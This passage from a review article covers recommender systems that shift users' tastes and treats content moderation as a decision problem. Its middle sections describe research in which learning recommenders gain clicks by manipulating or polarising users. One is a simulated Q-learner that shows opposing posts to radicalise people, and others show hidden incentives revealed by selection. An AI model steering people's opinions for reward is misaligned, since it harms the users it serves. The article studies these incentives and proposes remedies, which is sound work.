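Chee and colleagues' conclusions depend heavily on the attraction model, because the penalty has no effect without it. Their main experiment assumes very malleable users. It sets β to 0.15 and α to 0.5 for harmless films, so the last harmless film someone watched makes up half of their new taste. Harmful films have half as much influence, with α at 0.25. When they made harmful films relatively more attractive, the gradient method's advantage over alternation disappeared. Raising β, so that users kept more of their original tastes, also reduced the advantage.

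Field evidence suggests that tastes are much more stable than this, at least over a month or two. Kalra's users viewed fewer toxic posts but became 18% more likely to share each one they saw. Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%. Political attitudes did not differ detectably between the two groups afterwards, and the survey was large enough to rule out a change of five percentage points.

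Grüning and Katsaros found something similar in two trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. The second trial cut views of offensive posts by 95%. After 60 days, users' visits, reading and posting had not changed significantly, and neither had their posting of offensive content. This is limited evidence about tastes because people may not have been seeing much offensive material before the trial. In the first trial, users saw an average of about two offensive comments a month. Neither trial measured what people looked at elsewhere.

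If tastes barely change, the fixed-taste theorem is the better guide, and a platform that has cleaned up its own feed has little more to gain from a harm penalty. But a month may be too short to detect a slow drift, and a few people could change a lot without moving the average much.

Users may also resist changes in their own opinions. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who respond to such drift by changing what they consume, whereas earlier models assumed that content always influences whoever sees it. If a user noticed a growing appetite for stunts and started skipping them, their tastes would not settle where the attraction model predicts.

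### Harm on the way to the long run

The stationary objective counts only what happens after tastes have settled. A policy that exposed a teenager to self-harm material for a year and then led to a harmless steady state would score as well as one that was harmless throughout. In the film experiment this hardly matters, because tastes settle within a few films. If real tastes take years to settle, users spend most of their time in the period that the objective leaves out. An MDP with a discount factor would count that period, but the calculation would be harder.

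Penalties can also fail when harm is delayed. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) considers harm that becomes visible only later, for example when users leave. A system may respond with a temporary penalty on similar content, but once the penalty fades and the same circumstances return, the same policy can set off the same harmful cascade. Because of the Markov property, a system whose state contains no record of the earlier episode can't treat the second one differently.

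### Harmful to whom?

The model also requires a known list of harmful items that is the same for everyone. No moderation system catches everything, and people disagree about what belongs on the list. In the experiment, a film counts as harmful for every viewer if its IMDb rating for profanity is "severe".

In *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, a later paper from the same Cornell group, Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025) treat harm as something that differs between users. They matched MovieLens ratings with content warnings voted on by volunteers, such as whether an animal dies. Voters were more evenly split on about one warning for every four that at least three-quarters of voters supported. Films with blood or gore had lower ratings on average, yet 57% of a sample of 1,000 users rated them higher than other films. A rule that treats gore as harmful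 would therefore protect some users and annoy others.

Kovacs and colleagues also found that ordinary personalised recommenders suggested fewer items with warnings than users had in their own histories. This is mildly reassuring, but they tested only one round of recommendations, so they couldn't detect any feedback from recommendations changing users' tastes.

Other recent work also adapts the limit to the person. *SafeCRS* (2026) infers from a conversation which content would be unsuitable for that user, instead of applying one limit to all. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, adjust film recommendations for people at risk of suicide:

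score = relevance + 0.2 · vulnerability · (comfort − risk)

All four quantities lie between 0 and 1. A language model rated each film's comfort and risk from its title, genres and synopsis. The thriller *Copycat* got a risk of 0.7 and a comfort of 0.3, while *Toy Story* got a risk of 0.05 and a comfort of 0.85. Suppose *Copycat* has a relevance of 0.8 to someone and *Toy Story* has 0.7. *Copycat* ranks higher when vulnerability is 0. When vulnerability is 1, *Toy Story* ranks higher, with a score of 0.86 against 0.72.

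In simulation, harmful films made up 9.2% of the top ten recommendations without the adjustment and 0% with it at maximum vulnerability. Unlike in Chee's model, the penalty works even when users' tastes are fixed, because this recommender could otherwise show the harmful films itself. A standard measure of ranking accuracy fell by about a third, from 0.220 to 0.150. Much of that loss probably came from the bonus for comforting films, whose share of recommendations rose from 53% to 97%. The simulation included no patients, and it left open how a platform would measure vulnerability and whether comforting films such as *Toy Story* help vulnerable users.

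### Tastes that nobody observes

Chee and colleagues had no data on what people chose or how their tastes changed. They inferred each user's starting taste from film ratings with matrix factorisation, which gives each user and each film a list of numbers so that the product of a user's list and a film's list approximates the known rating. The fit was poor, with a typical error of 1.4 to 1.9 stars, depending on the genre, on a scale from 0.5 to 5. Kovacs and colleagues got an error of about 0.8 on a larger set of ratings from the same website. The experiment therefore compares the policies on 100 invented users per genre who only loosely resemble real ones.

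A platform would have better data on clicks, but it would still not know the harmful share, which the whole calculation depends on. That share describes what people choose when they ignore the feed, and most of those choices happen on other sites, which the platform doesn't log.

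## Whether a recommender can gain by changing its users' opinions

Chee and colleagues simulated a recommender that reduced harm by predicting how users' tastes would change. A platform could use the same predictions to raise engagement by steering users toward tastes that are easier to serve. Someone who clicks on nearly every video about one football club is a more reliable source of clicks than someone with a mild interest in many things, so a feed might gain by making the second person more like the first.

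The general argument has three premises:

1. Recommendations affect users' opinions.
2. Users' opinions affect what they click.
3. The system adopts whatever policy collects the most clicks over time.

If some change in users' opinions brings in more clicks than are lost while producing it, a policy that produces the change will score higher than one that doesn't. The system then has an incentive to change opinions, in the sense that a higher score is available. It needs no concept of an opinion, because it can learn from experience that certain early posts tend to lead to many later clicks. Most of the dispute is about how often this condition holds in real feeds, and what a designer should do when it does.

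### Drawing the incentive

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, credit this concern to the computer scientist Stuart Russell and make it precise with a causal influence diagram. The diagram shows what affects what, with squares for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow shows an effect, and a dashed arrow into a square shows information available to the system for that decision.

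In the simplest diagram of a feed, each recommendation affects the next state, which determines the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans use two imaginary students to show what this leaves out. Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she follows politics and Bob because his friends were in the photos. The system has identical records of them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another circle, θ, for the interests that the system can't see. Since reading can change interests, an arrow also runs from each recommendation to the user's later interests, which creates this path:

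recommendation → later interests → later clicks → reward

A system has an "instrumental control incentive" on anything that lies on a path from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. The path shows only that influencing users could pay, since the diagram doesn't show how strong each effect is or in which direction it runs. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add two definitions:

- User tampering is *learnable* if the system can affect the user's interests in a way that would raise its expected reward.
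- A policy *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend in a world where recommendations had no effect on later interests.

Tampering can be learnable without any policy exploiting it, for example because the learner has too little data to discover the effect.

The definition of exploiting covers policies that take their own influence into account, whether that influence is good or bad. In the Fresh/Tired example, a recommender with γ = 0.9 shows quality posts because they keep the user Fresh. If posts had no effect on mood, it would show bait. So if mood counts as part of θ, showing quality posts exploits user tampering.

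### Why this is not reward tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering a form of transition tampering. They distinguish it from reward tampering, which researchers had already studied and in which a system interferes with the rule that scores it. Although users' reactions determine the system's reward, the reward function itself is a fixed rule, such as one point per click. A system that changed the rule so that skips also scored a point would be tampering with its reward. When a user comes to like political posts and clicks on more of them, the rule stays the same, but the chance that a given recommendation leads to a click changes. That chance is part of the MDP's transition probabilities.

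The distinction matters because several remedies for reward tampering assume that the hidden quantity at risk does not affect the next state. That assumption fails in a feed, where the hidden quantity is the user's interests and the next state includes a record of clicks, which depend on those interests. The system needs that record to learn which recommendations work.

Another remedy that could carry over in principle is for the designer to model the user's preferences at the start, then reward the system for the engagement this model predicts instead of actual engagement. But if someone later becomes interested in politics on their own, the feed would still treat them as uninterested. Fixing that requires a model of how preferences change without the feed's influence, a problem Kasirzadeh and Evans consider unsolved.

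### A simulated feed that polarises

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender to see whether an ordinary learning algorithm would exploit user tampering. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the user has a separate probability of clicking on each source.

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
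| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The state records how many posts from each source the system has shown and how many the user has clicked, so the system must infer the user's politics from these counts. The reward is 1 per click, and the discount factor γ is 0.999.

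Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into the simulator. Each time the system shows a left-wing user a right-wing post, the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a cap of 0.75. (The formula in their appendix puts the cap at 1.) Right-wing users respond to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists don't polarise. They based the effect on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, though they describe their version as greatly simplified.

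Suppose the factor is always 1.1 and the user is strongly left-wing. Showing 30 left-wing posts gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing posts first gets only 0.7 clicks, but it raises the chance of a click on each left-wing post to the cap of 0.75. The remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, then get 23 × 0.75 = 17.25 clicks, for a total of 17.95.

The learner found a strategy of this kind using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed their politics. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts for the second quarter and mainly left-wing posts for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with four new types of user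 that weren't in its training.

A cruder rule, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had done best, scored about as well. About three of its ten random posts come from the opposing side, so it polarises users too, and the comparison doesn't show how much the learner gained by changing its users' opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans treat the cruder rule as a safer strategy, and they find it alarming that training kept arriving at the polarising one when the safer one scored nearly as well.

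The simulation is good evidence that a standard algorithm can find a way to gain clicks by changing users if one exists, but it is no evidence that one does, because the result depends on the simulator's rule for how opinions change. If users moved towards whatever they saw, as in Chee's attraction model, right-wing posts would make a left-wing user less left-wing and the strategy would fail. The size of the effect also matters. With a factor of 1.01, the first right-wing post loses 0.3 clicks and adds only 0.004 to each of the 29 posts that follow, or 0.116 in total. The factor has to exceed about 1.026 for a single opposing post to gain more clicks than it loses.

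### Learners that ignore the future

Even with a factor of 1.1, the strategy produces a net gain only if at least nine posts remain, because with fewer there isn't time to make up for the initial loss. One objection to the whole argument is therefore that many feeds optimise only the next response, as Kuaishou's OneRec does, and so can't gain from changing users' opinions.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that a recommender may still learn to change its users even when the discount factor γ is zero, so that it considers only the next click. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training. A present incentive that isn't revealed is *hidden*. When γ is zero, the incentive to change users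 normally stays hidden, but other parts of the training can reveal it.

In one of their tests, an agent plays a game against its own past self. Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating on the current turn but lowers the next turn's reward by 1. The choice between bait and quality in the Fresh/Tired example has the same structure. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect, and ordinary training produced that result almost every time.

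Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train together and copies of the best 20% regularly replace the worst 20%. Learners that happened to cooperate did better over several turns, so the process copied them. In large populations, cooperation often became common even though each learner's own training still ignored future rewards.

Even without such selection, Q-learning with γ = 0 failed in three of five runs, where it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that mostly repeats its previous action usually earns −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates. Cooperation can then look as good as defection, although defecting would always earn more on the current turn.

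Platform engineers also select among recommenders, testing several versions and keeping the one with the best retention or watch time. They could unknowingly select a version because it raised retention by changing its users, even if that version had learned only to predict the next click. This selection is probably much weaker than in the experiment, since a company compares far fewer versions.

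Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also shifted users' interests faster and further. Among equally accurate learners, the extra shift appeared only above 60% accuracy, so stronger learners may be more of a concern. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news feed.

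### Removing the incentive from the objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) changes what the system maximises. It calls a part of the world "delicate" if a reward for it is hard to write and deliberate action could easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The method gives the system credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. In the diagram, this means deleting the arrow from recommendations to later interests.

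In the polarisation example, the system would score each plan as if the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post stayed at 0.4. Seven right-wing posts would then lose 2.1 clicks with no later gain. If the user became more left-wing for some other reason, the feed could still respond. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent hurrying towards an ice cream while someone blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river, because the short path then gives a reward of 10 and the long way only 1. Under the new objective, pushing gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

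The designer has to specify how the delicate part would have evolved without the system's influence. The designer could assume that it stays fixed, follows some general rule, or changes as it would under a trusted policy. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three assumptions in the simulated news feed. Each slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy. None stopped it, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

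A system with no incentive to change people may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if these side effects are unlikely to do harm, which is hard to prove. Over more than one step, experiments can't measure the quantity their system maximises, because it combines the user's actual feed with the opinions the same user would have had under a different feed. A platform would need a simulator or further assumptions to estimate it.

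### Estimating shifts and penalising them

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalise changes in users' preferences, including those that nothing in the system's objective encourages. They propose predicting, before deployment, how a policy would shift those preferences and comparing this with shifts that seem safe.

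Logs contain users' choices but not their preferences, so Carroll and colleagues train a neural network that takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability for each possible preference. A separate formula, which they assume is known, turns those preferences into a predicted choice from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match what users chose. To test a new policy, they have it pick a slate, use the network to simulate the user's choice, add both to the history, and repeat. Averaging many runs shows how preferences would likely change under a policy that nobody has used.

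One experiment tested this on simulated users. Each preference and each item is a direction on a circle, and an item's value to the user is the cosine of the angle between them, from 1 when they coincide to −1 when they are opposite. Users start near 130°. Their choices are less random around 80° and least random around 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement from users at those points. Users also tend to adopt preferences that suit the feed they expect. A recommender that planned ahead drove users to a small region near 270°, far from where they began. A myopic recommender (γ = 0) pushed them the same way but less strongly, while under random recommendations they drifted towards 80°.

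The penalty uses three totals for the items that users choose under a policy:

- E is their value under the preferences users have at the time.
- I is the value of the same items under users' initial preferences.
- N is their value under the preferences that users would have had with random recommendations, which Carroll and colleagues call "natural" shifts.

They measure departure from initial preferences as E − I and departure from natural shifts as E − N. Subtracting both, with weights ν₁ and ν₂, gives

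E − ν₁(E − I) − ν₂(E − N) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)·E + ν₁·I + ν₂·N

If both weights are one-third, the three totals count equally, so maximising the penalised objective means maximising E + I + N. Carroll and colleagues used these weights. The table gives their "oracle" results, which they obtained with access to the simulated users' true preferences. The sums differ slightly from the columns because of rounding.

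| Recommender | E | I | N | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning ahead, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

For the recommender that plans ahead, the penalty lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 and raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. The sum combines three scores for the same items, and only the first is based on the preferences users held when they chose, so the rise doesn't mean users were two and a half times better off. A rise was also likely because the penalised recommender had been trained to maximise this sum.

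The negative figures are more informative. Without the penalty, users chose items that were, on balance, slightly bad by the standards they started with and worse by those they would have had under random recommendations. The comparison doesn't depend much on the equal weights, since the unpenalised recommender would score higher only if I and N each counted for less than about a fifth as much as E.

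A real platform would have to rely on the learned model of users. A penalised policy trained on simulated choices still scored 15.52 under true preferences, against 3.36 for an unpenalised one. Evaluation with the learned model ranked the policies correctly, but it scored the unpenalised policy from the table at 8.91 instead of 6.33, understating the problem with the policy a platform would most need to catch.

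Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a recommender would gain by shifting users' preferences, so their experiment can't show how common such settings are. The penalty is also cautious by design. It counts against the recommender when users depart from their initial preferences, for example when someone discovers opera through the feed.

### Past, present or future preferences

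A designer who adds up three points of view doesn't have to choose between them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the designer does choose. It extends the MDP so that the reward depends on θ, which here means the person's whole state of mind. The same person can therefore score the same recommendation differently at different times.

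In the main example, a system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each further exposure at +100. Before converting, he wants the system never to show him such material, even if he becomes a believer, but afterwards he always wants to see it, so no policy is best by both his earlier and his later preferences.

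A recommender that maximises total engagement counts every click equally, so it implicitly uses the preferences Bob has at each moment. Converting him loses 100 on the first step, breaks even by the second and is ahead from the third, so the recommender converts him if the horizon is three steps or longer. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the average reward after the change exceeds the best average available without it, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to cause the change.

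They compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose preferences judge each step | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's at that moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Final | The user's at the end | Permits any influence that the user comes to approve of |
| Initial | The user's at the start | Locks in old preferences, or pursues a goal the user has come to hate |
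| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the system | Can't help users improve on that path, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time | The user's at that moment, with no change to how preferences evolve | Often allows only doing nothing |
| Myopic | The user's at that moment, one step ahead | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
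| Unambiguous improvement | Every set the user could come to have | Often allows only doing nothing |

A system that optimizes for a user's initial preferences gets no credit for making that user easier to please. But if Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will act to keep him one. Optimizing for initial preferences can also reward changing the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant optimizing for his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, leaving him worse off by 10 per step by his new standards.

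Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, in the last row, accepts a policy only if it ranks at least as high as having no system under every set of preferences the user might come to have. It then picks a Pareto-optimal policy from those that pass, treating each set of preferences as a separate objective. This permits influence that the user would welcome both now and under any preferences they might later have. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to leave him alone.

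The mathematics doesn't determine which objective is right. Suppose Bob belonged to a cult and the material would help him leave. The numbers could be the same, but most people would now want the system to influence him. The cases differ in what Bob's preferences are about and how he came to have them, which the numbers don't represent.

It might help to consider what users want to want. *Recommended Selves* cites an experiment in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own use and kept them until the final weeks, without any reward. Such limits reflect how people wish to behave, which a viewing log can't capture. But a recommender could also gain by influencing these wishes, since they can change too.

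### Compared with what?

Three of the eight objectives (natural shifts, constrained real-time and unambiguous improvement) need a baseline, as does the penalty for departing from natural shifts. But a feed arguably has no natural baseline. Without the current ranking, the platform might show posts by date or at random, or the user might read a newspaper instead, and each would shape opinions differently. Random recommendations aren't neutral, since they changed preferences in both Farquhar's and Carroll's simulations.

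Carroll and colleagues concede the difficulty in their 2024 paper, but reply that designers should be even more careful about influence where a baseline is hard to define. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how quickly a system may move someone's preferences from the path they would follow under a baseline policy. It adds that the right baseline depends on cultural and developmental context, so a limit that suits an adult might not suit a twelve-year-old. A platform could also use its existing recommender as the baseline, which would measure the influence each new version adds but accept whatever influence the existing one already has.

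### How strong the effect is on real feeds

Even with a good baseline, the incentive may be too weak to matter. In Kalra's experiment in India, a month of random posts made no detectable difference to political attitudes. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh describe "hedonic adaptation", people's tendency to return to their earlier opinions after a temporary change. A recommender that relied on a shift in opinion would have to keep giving up some reward to maintain it.

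A recommender can still benefit from a small effect if it lasts. In the polarisation example, if the user had 1,000 posts ahead of them instead of 30, an increase of less than 0.1% in their later clicks on their own side would offset the loss from showing one opposing post. A survey would probably miss an effect that small. But a learner would also have difficulty detecting the effect, which it must do to exploit it.

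Platforms' own tests may misjudge such effects. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains that when a new policy gets only a small share of the traffic, the behaviour of users and creators still largely reflects the old policy. The measured effect can therefore differ from the effect of a full launch.

Changing a taste is also difficult to distinguish from discovering one. In Luo and colleagues' interpretation of their experiment with celebrity bedtime videos, the campaign gave the feed evidence of an existing interest that its usual rankings had rarely tested. They support this with data on which users responded and how their feeds changed. But clicks and celebrity videos could also have increased if the campaign had created the taste. In either case, people at the platform chose the campaign, so the experiment doesn't show a recommender that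 had learned to change its users.

Sometimes a platform gains by reducing its influence. Facebook (2021) reported that a recommender can amplify users' preferences for certain behaviours, and described a test on a large video service. The service ranked videos with borderline nudity lower for users who had consistently seen a lot of them, and overall engagement rose by 2%. If the old ranking had been strengthening a taste for such videos, this apparently reduced engagement.

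None of these tests checks for user tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it. Such a test would compare a feed's policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people. Researchers can remove that effect only in a simulator, so the result would depend on the simulator's assumptions about how people change their minds.

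## Content moderation as a decision problem

Chee's film experiment assumed that the platform already knew which items were harmful and kept them out of its feed. A real moderation system has to find them first, and posts keep collecting views in the meantime. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 15,000 people were reviewing over 2 million posts a day for Meta in December 2021, when users were sharing billions. Software therefore has to decide on most posts without human review, and it also chooses which ones the reviewers see.

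The decisions about a post over its life form an MDP:

- The state holds the estimated probability p that the post breaks the content rules, the views it is likely to get, and the number of posts already waiting for review.
- The actions are to leave the post up, demote it, send it to a human or remove it.
- The costs are views of violating posts, wrongful removal of acceptable ones, and reviewers' time.

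The state changes as users view and report the post. Each post sent to review also lengthens the wait for others, so the system can't treat posts separately.

### A slow post and a fast one

Suppose two posts each have a 60% chance of violating the rules. Each draws views for 100 hours, one at 200 an hour and the other at 10,000. The loss is 1 for every thousand views of a violating post, 20 for a wrongful removal, 10 for a wrongful demotion and 1 for a review. Demotion cuts views by three-quarters. A review gives the right answer after five hours, during which the post stays up.

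| Action | Expected cost, slow post | Expected cost, fast post |
|---|---|---|
| Leave up | 12 | 600 |
| Demote | 7 | 154 |
| Send to a human | 1.6 | 31 |
| Remove | 8 | 8 |

The slow post gets only 1,000 views while it waits, so the loss from review is 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6, and review is the best choice. The fast post gets 50,000 views, so immediate removal is better. Review is better than immediate removal if the post will get fewer than about 11,700 views before it is reviewed. The slow post reaches that number in 58 hours and the fast one in 70 minutes, so the best action depends on the wait for review as well as on the post.

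It also depends on why wrongful removal is bad. In the table, it counts as a wrong to the author, equally serious for every post. If it is instead a loss to the audience of 1 for every thousand views an acceptable post would have had, the loss from removing the slow post is still 8, but the loss from removing the fast one is 400. Review is then better for both posts.

The system could also take the fast post down immediately and let a reviewer restore it. If five hours offline is a loss of 5 to an innocent author instead of 20, the expected loss from this option is 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3, lower than anything in the table for the fast post.

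### Which post to review next

*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways of ordering a review queue. LinkedIn has used the probability of a violation alone. Meta has multiplied that probability by the post's recent views. *QUEST* (2021), which describes a simulator of Facebook's review queues, considers predicted views instead.

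None of these rules accounts for what the platform could learn by waiting. In Gocmen's example, one text post and one video arrive in each period, and there is time to review one post. A text post does harm of 2 in each of five periods. A video does harm of 3 in its first period, after which it is equally likely to die out or to go viral and do harm of 6 in each of the next four. A new video does more harm than a new text post, both in the current period (3 against 2) and in expected total (15 against 10), so ranking by either measure means reviewing every video and no text posts. Total harm is then 10 per period. But half of those reviews go to videos that would have died out anyway. If reviewers wait a period, check only the videos that go viral, and otherwise check the newest text post, total harm falls to 8 per period.

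Gocmen and colleagues derive this order by putting a price λ on each review. The lowest expected cost of a post in state s is

V(s) = min( λ, c(s) + Σ P(s′ | s) · V(s′) )

where c(s) is the harm it does in the current period. The first option is to review now and the second is to wait, and reviewers should take the posts for which waiting costs most. In the example λ is 10, the harm prevented by reviewing one more text post. Waiting costs 16 for a video that has gone viral, 10 for a new text post, and 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 for a new video.

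They tested a simplified version on the view histories of real YouTube videos, with invented probabilities of violation. It cut views of violating posts by at least 3.6% compared with the three existing rules, or gave the same protection with 11% to 20% fewer reviews. Their objective doesn't count the benefit of restoring a post that software wrongly took down. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), several volunteer Reddit moderators said they check the posts caught by automatic filters first, often so they can quickly reinstate those caught by mistake.

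### Meta's bandit for risk scores

Meta has many risk models, each built to detect a particular kind of violation, and their scores aren't comparable. A score of 0.8 for hate speech may indicate a worse problem than 0.9 for nudity. Meta at first gave each type of violation a fixed share of reviewers' time, then switched to one general model for everything. Avadhanula and colleagues went back to the separate scores and used a contextual bandit to put them on a common scale:

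predicted severity = maxᵢ (βᵢ + uᵢ) · xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the score from model i, βᵢ is a factor learned from reviewers' decisions, and uᵢ is a bonus for uncertainty, as in LinUCB. The real system uses several factors per model, for different ranges of scores.

Suppose the hate-speech model scored two posts at 0.8, and reviewers rated their severity at 4 and 0. Regression gives a factor of (0.8 × 4)/(0.8² + 0.8²) = 2.5, so the next post with that score has a predicted severity of 2. If the nudity model scored two posts at 0.9 and reviewers rated them at 1 and 0, its factor is 0.56 and the next such post has a predicted severity of 0.5. Without the bonus, the hate-speech post goes first despite its lower score.

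The bandit chooses which posts reviewers see, and the reviewers decide which to remove. Posts that spread faster move up the queue. The bandit learns only from reviewed posts, using the severity that the reviewer assigns, which is zero for an acceptable post. The factors change every five minutes and older decisions count for less, because people who break the rules keep changing their wording to avoid detection. When users attacked black footballers with racist emojis after the European Championship final, Meta quickly wrote a new risk model for that combination, and the bandit could learn from reviews how much weight to give it.

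Meta compared the bandit with the general model in August 2021, over about 2.1 million reviews. The bandit raised "integrity value" by 13% with the same reviewer capacity. This metric multiplies each reviewed post's severity by its predicted future views plus a constant, and adds up the results. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the bandit probably helped, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old system would have needed 780,000 more hours of review a year to match it. That estimate must be about as uncertain. The metric doesn't count acceptable posts that reviewers removed by mistake.

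### Posts that nobody labels

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) shows that an uncertainty bonus like Meta's can fail when the software also learns from reviewers' decisions what to remove automatically.

In this model, the software observes a post's type but not how harmful it is. It decides at once whether to keep or remove the post, whether to add it to the review queue, and which waiting post a reviewer should take next. The reviewer discovers the true harm and reverses any mistake.

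One of their simulations has two types of post. A text post is equally likely to do 1 unit of harm or 1 unit of good per period, while a video has a 95% chance of doing harm and a 5% chance of doing good, in the same amounts. Without review, the software loses an average of 0.5 per period on a text post whether it keeps or removes it, but only 0.05 on a video if it has learned to remove videos. Reviewers' time is therefore more valuable when used on text posts.

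If r is this loss per period and ℓ is the post's lifetime, a post joins the queue when

β · r · ℓ ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting

Congestion matters because a post must meet a higher threshold to join a longer queue. With a text lifetime of 10,000 periods, a video lifetime of 1,000 and β set to about 0.007, a text post joins if no more than 35 others are waiting, while a video joins only if no other video is waiting.

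That works if the software's estimates already reflect that most videos are harmful. If they don't, an optimistic estimate sets r for videos at its maximum of 1, which allows up to eight videos to wait. But about 36 text posts are usually waiting, and reviewers always take from the longer queue (the two types take equally long to check), so they never reach a video. With no labels, the software keeps estimating that videos do no harm on average and leaves them all up. In the simulation, reviewers saw no videos in 100,000 periods.

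This is the problem of selective labels. The log would contain thousands of labelled text posts and no labelled videos, so collecting more of the same data wouldn't help, and checking accuracy on reviewed posts wouldn't reveal the problem. Lykouris and Weng solve this by adding a second queue that holds at most one post. When the software's estimate is too uncertain to show whether a type of post is harmful on average, the next post of that type goes into this queue, and reviewers check it before any others.

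Lykouris and Weng's guarantee limits regret, the average extra loss compared with an idealised planner that has the same reviewers. If the software sends nothing to review, regret can grow in proportion to the posts' lifetime. It can grow as fast if the software sends everything, because the queue lengthens until posts expire before anyone sees them. Under their rule, regret grows at most with the square root of the lifetime, so posts that last 100 times as long raise the bound only tenfold. Having to learn which types of post are harmful adds terms to the bound that shrink the longer the system runs.

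Regret is measured against a planner that can't review everything either, so an algorithm with low regret can still make many mistakes. The proof assumes that reviewers are always right, that a post's harm per period stays constant, and that each type of post stays as harmful as it was. Meta built its bandit partly because the last assumption doesn't hold.

Whether human reviewers should see the most toxic posts or the ones the model is least sure about depends on whether software may remove posts on its own. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) found that sending reviewers the uncertain posts made much better use of their decisions than sending the most toxic ones. But if only a human may remove a post, reviewers also need to see the obvious violations, and the paper suggests trying a mixture of both kinds.

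### Thresholds, limits and prices

The simplest rule removes every post whose p exceeds a threshold. If leaving a violating post up costs H and wrongful removal costs W, removing is better than leaving when

p > W / (W + H)

A 90% threshold therefore suits someone who thinks one wrongful removal is as bad as leaving nine violating posts up. At 99%, the ratio is 99 to one. With the costs in the first table, the threshold would be 50% for the slow post and 2% for the fast one, so a single threshold can't suit both.

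When violating posts surge, a fixed removal threshold leaves more of them up, while a limit on the number left up causes more wrongful removals. Suppose a platform gets 100 posts a day with a 90% chance of violating, 200 with a 50% chance and 700 with a 5% chance. Removing everything above 80% takes down 10 acceptable posts and leaves 135 violating ones. If an election doubles the first two groups, the same threshold takes down 20 acceptable posts and leaves 235 violating ones. To keep the number left up at 135, the platform must also remove half of the posts with a 50% chance, which raises wrongful removals to 120.

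If a moderation system penalizes each view of a harmful post, its removal decisions depend partly on audience size. When the penalty for wrongful removal is the same for every post, the system can remove a popular post with a 10% chance of being harmful and leave up an obscure one with a 60% chance.

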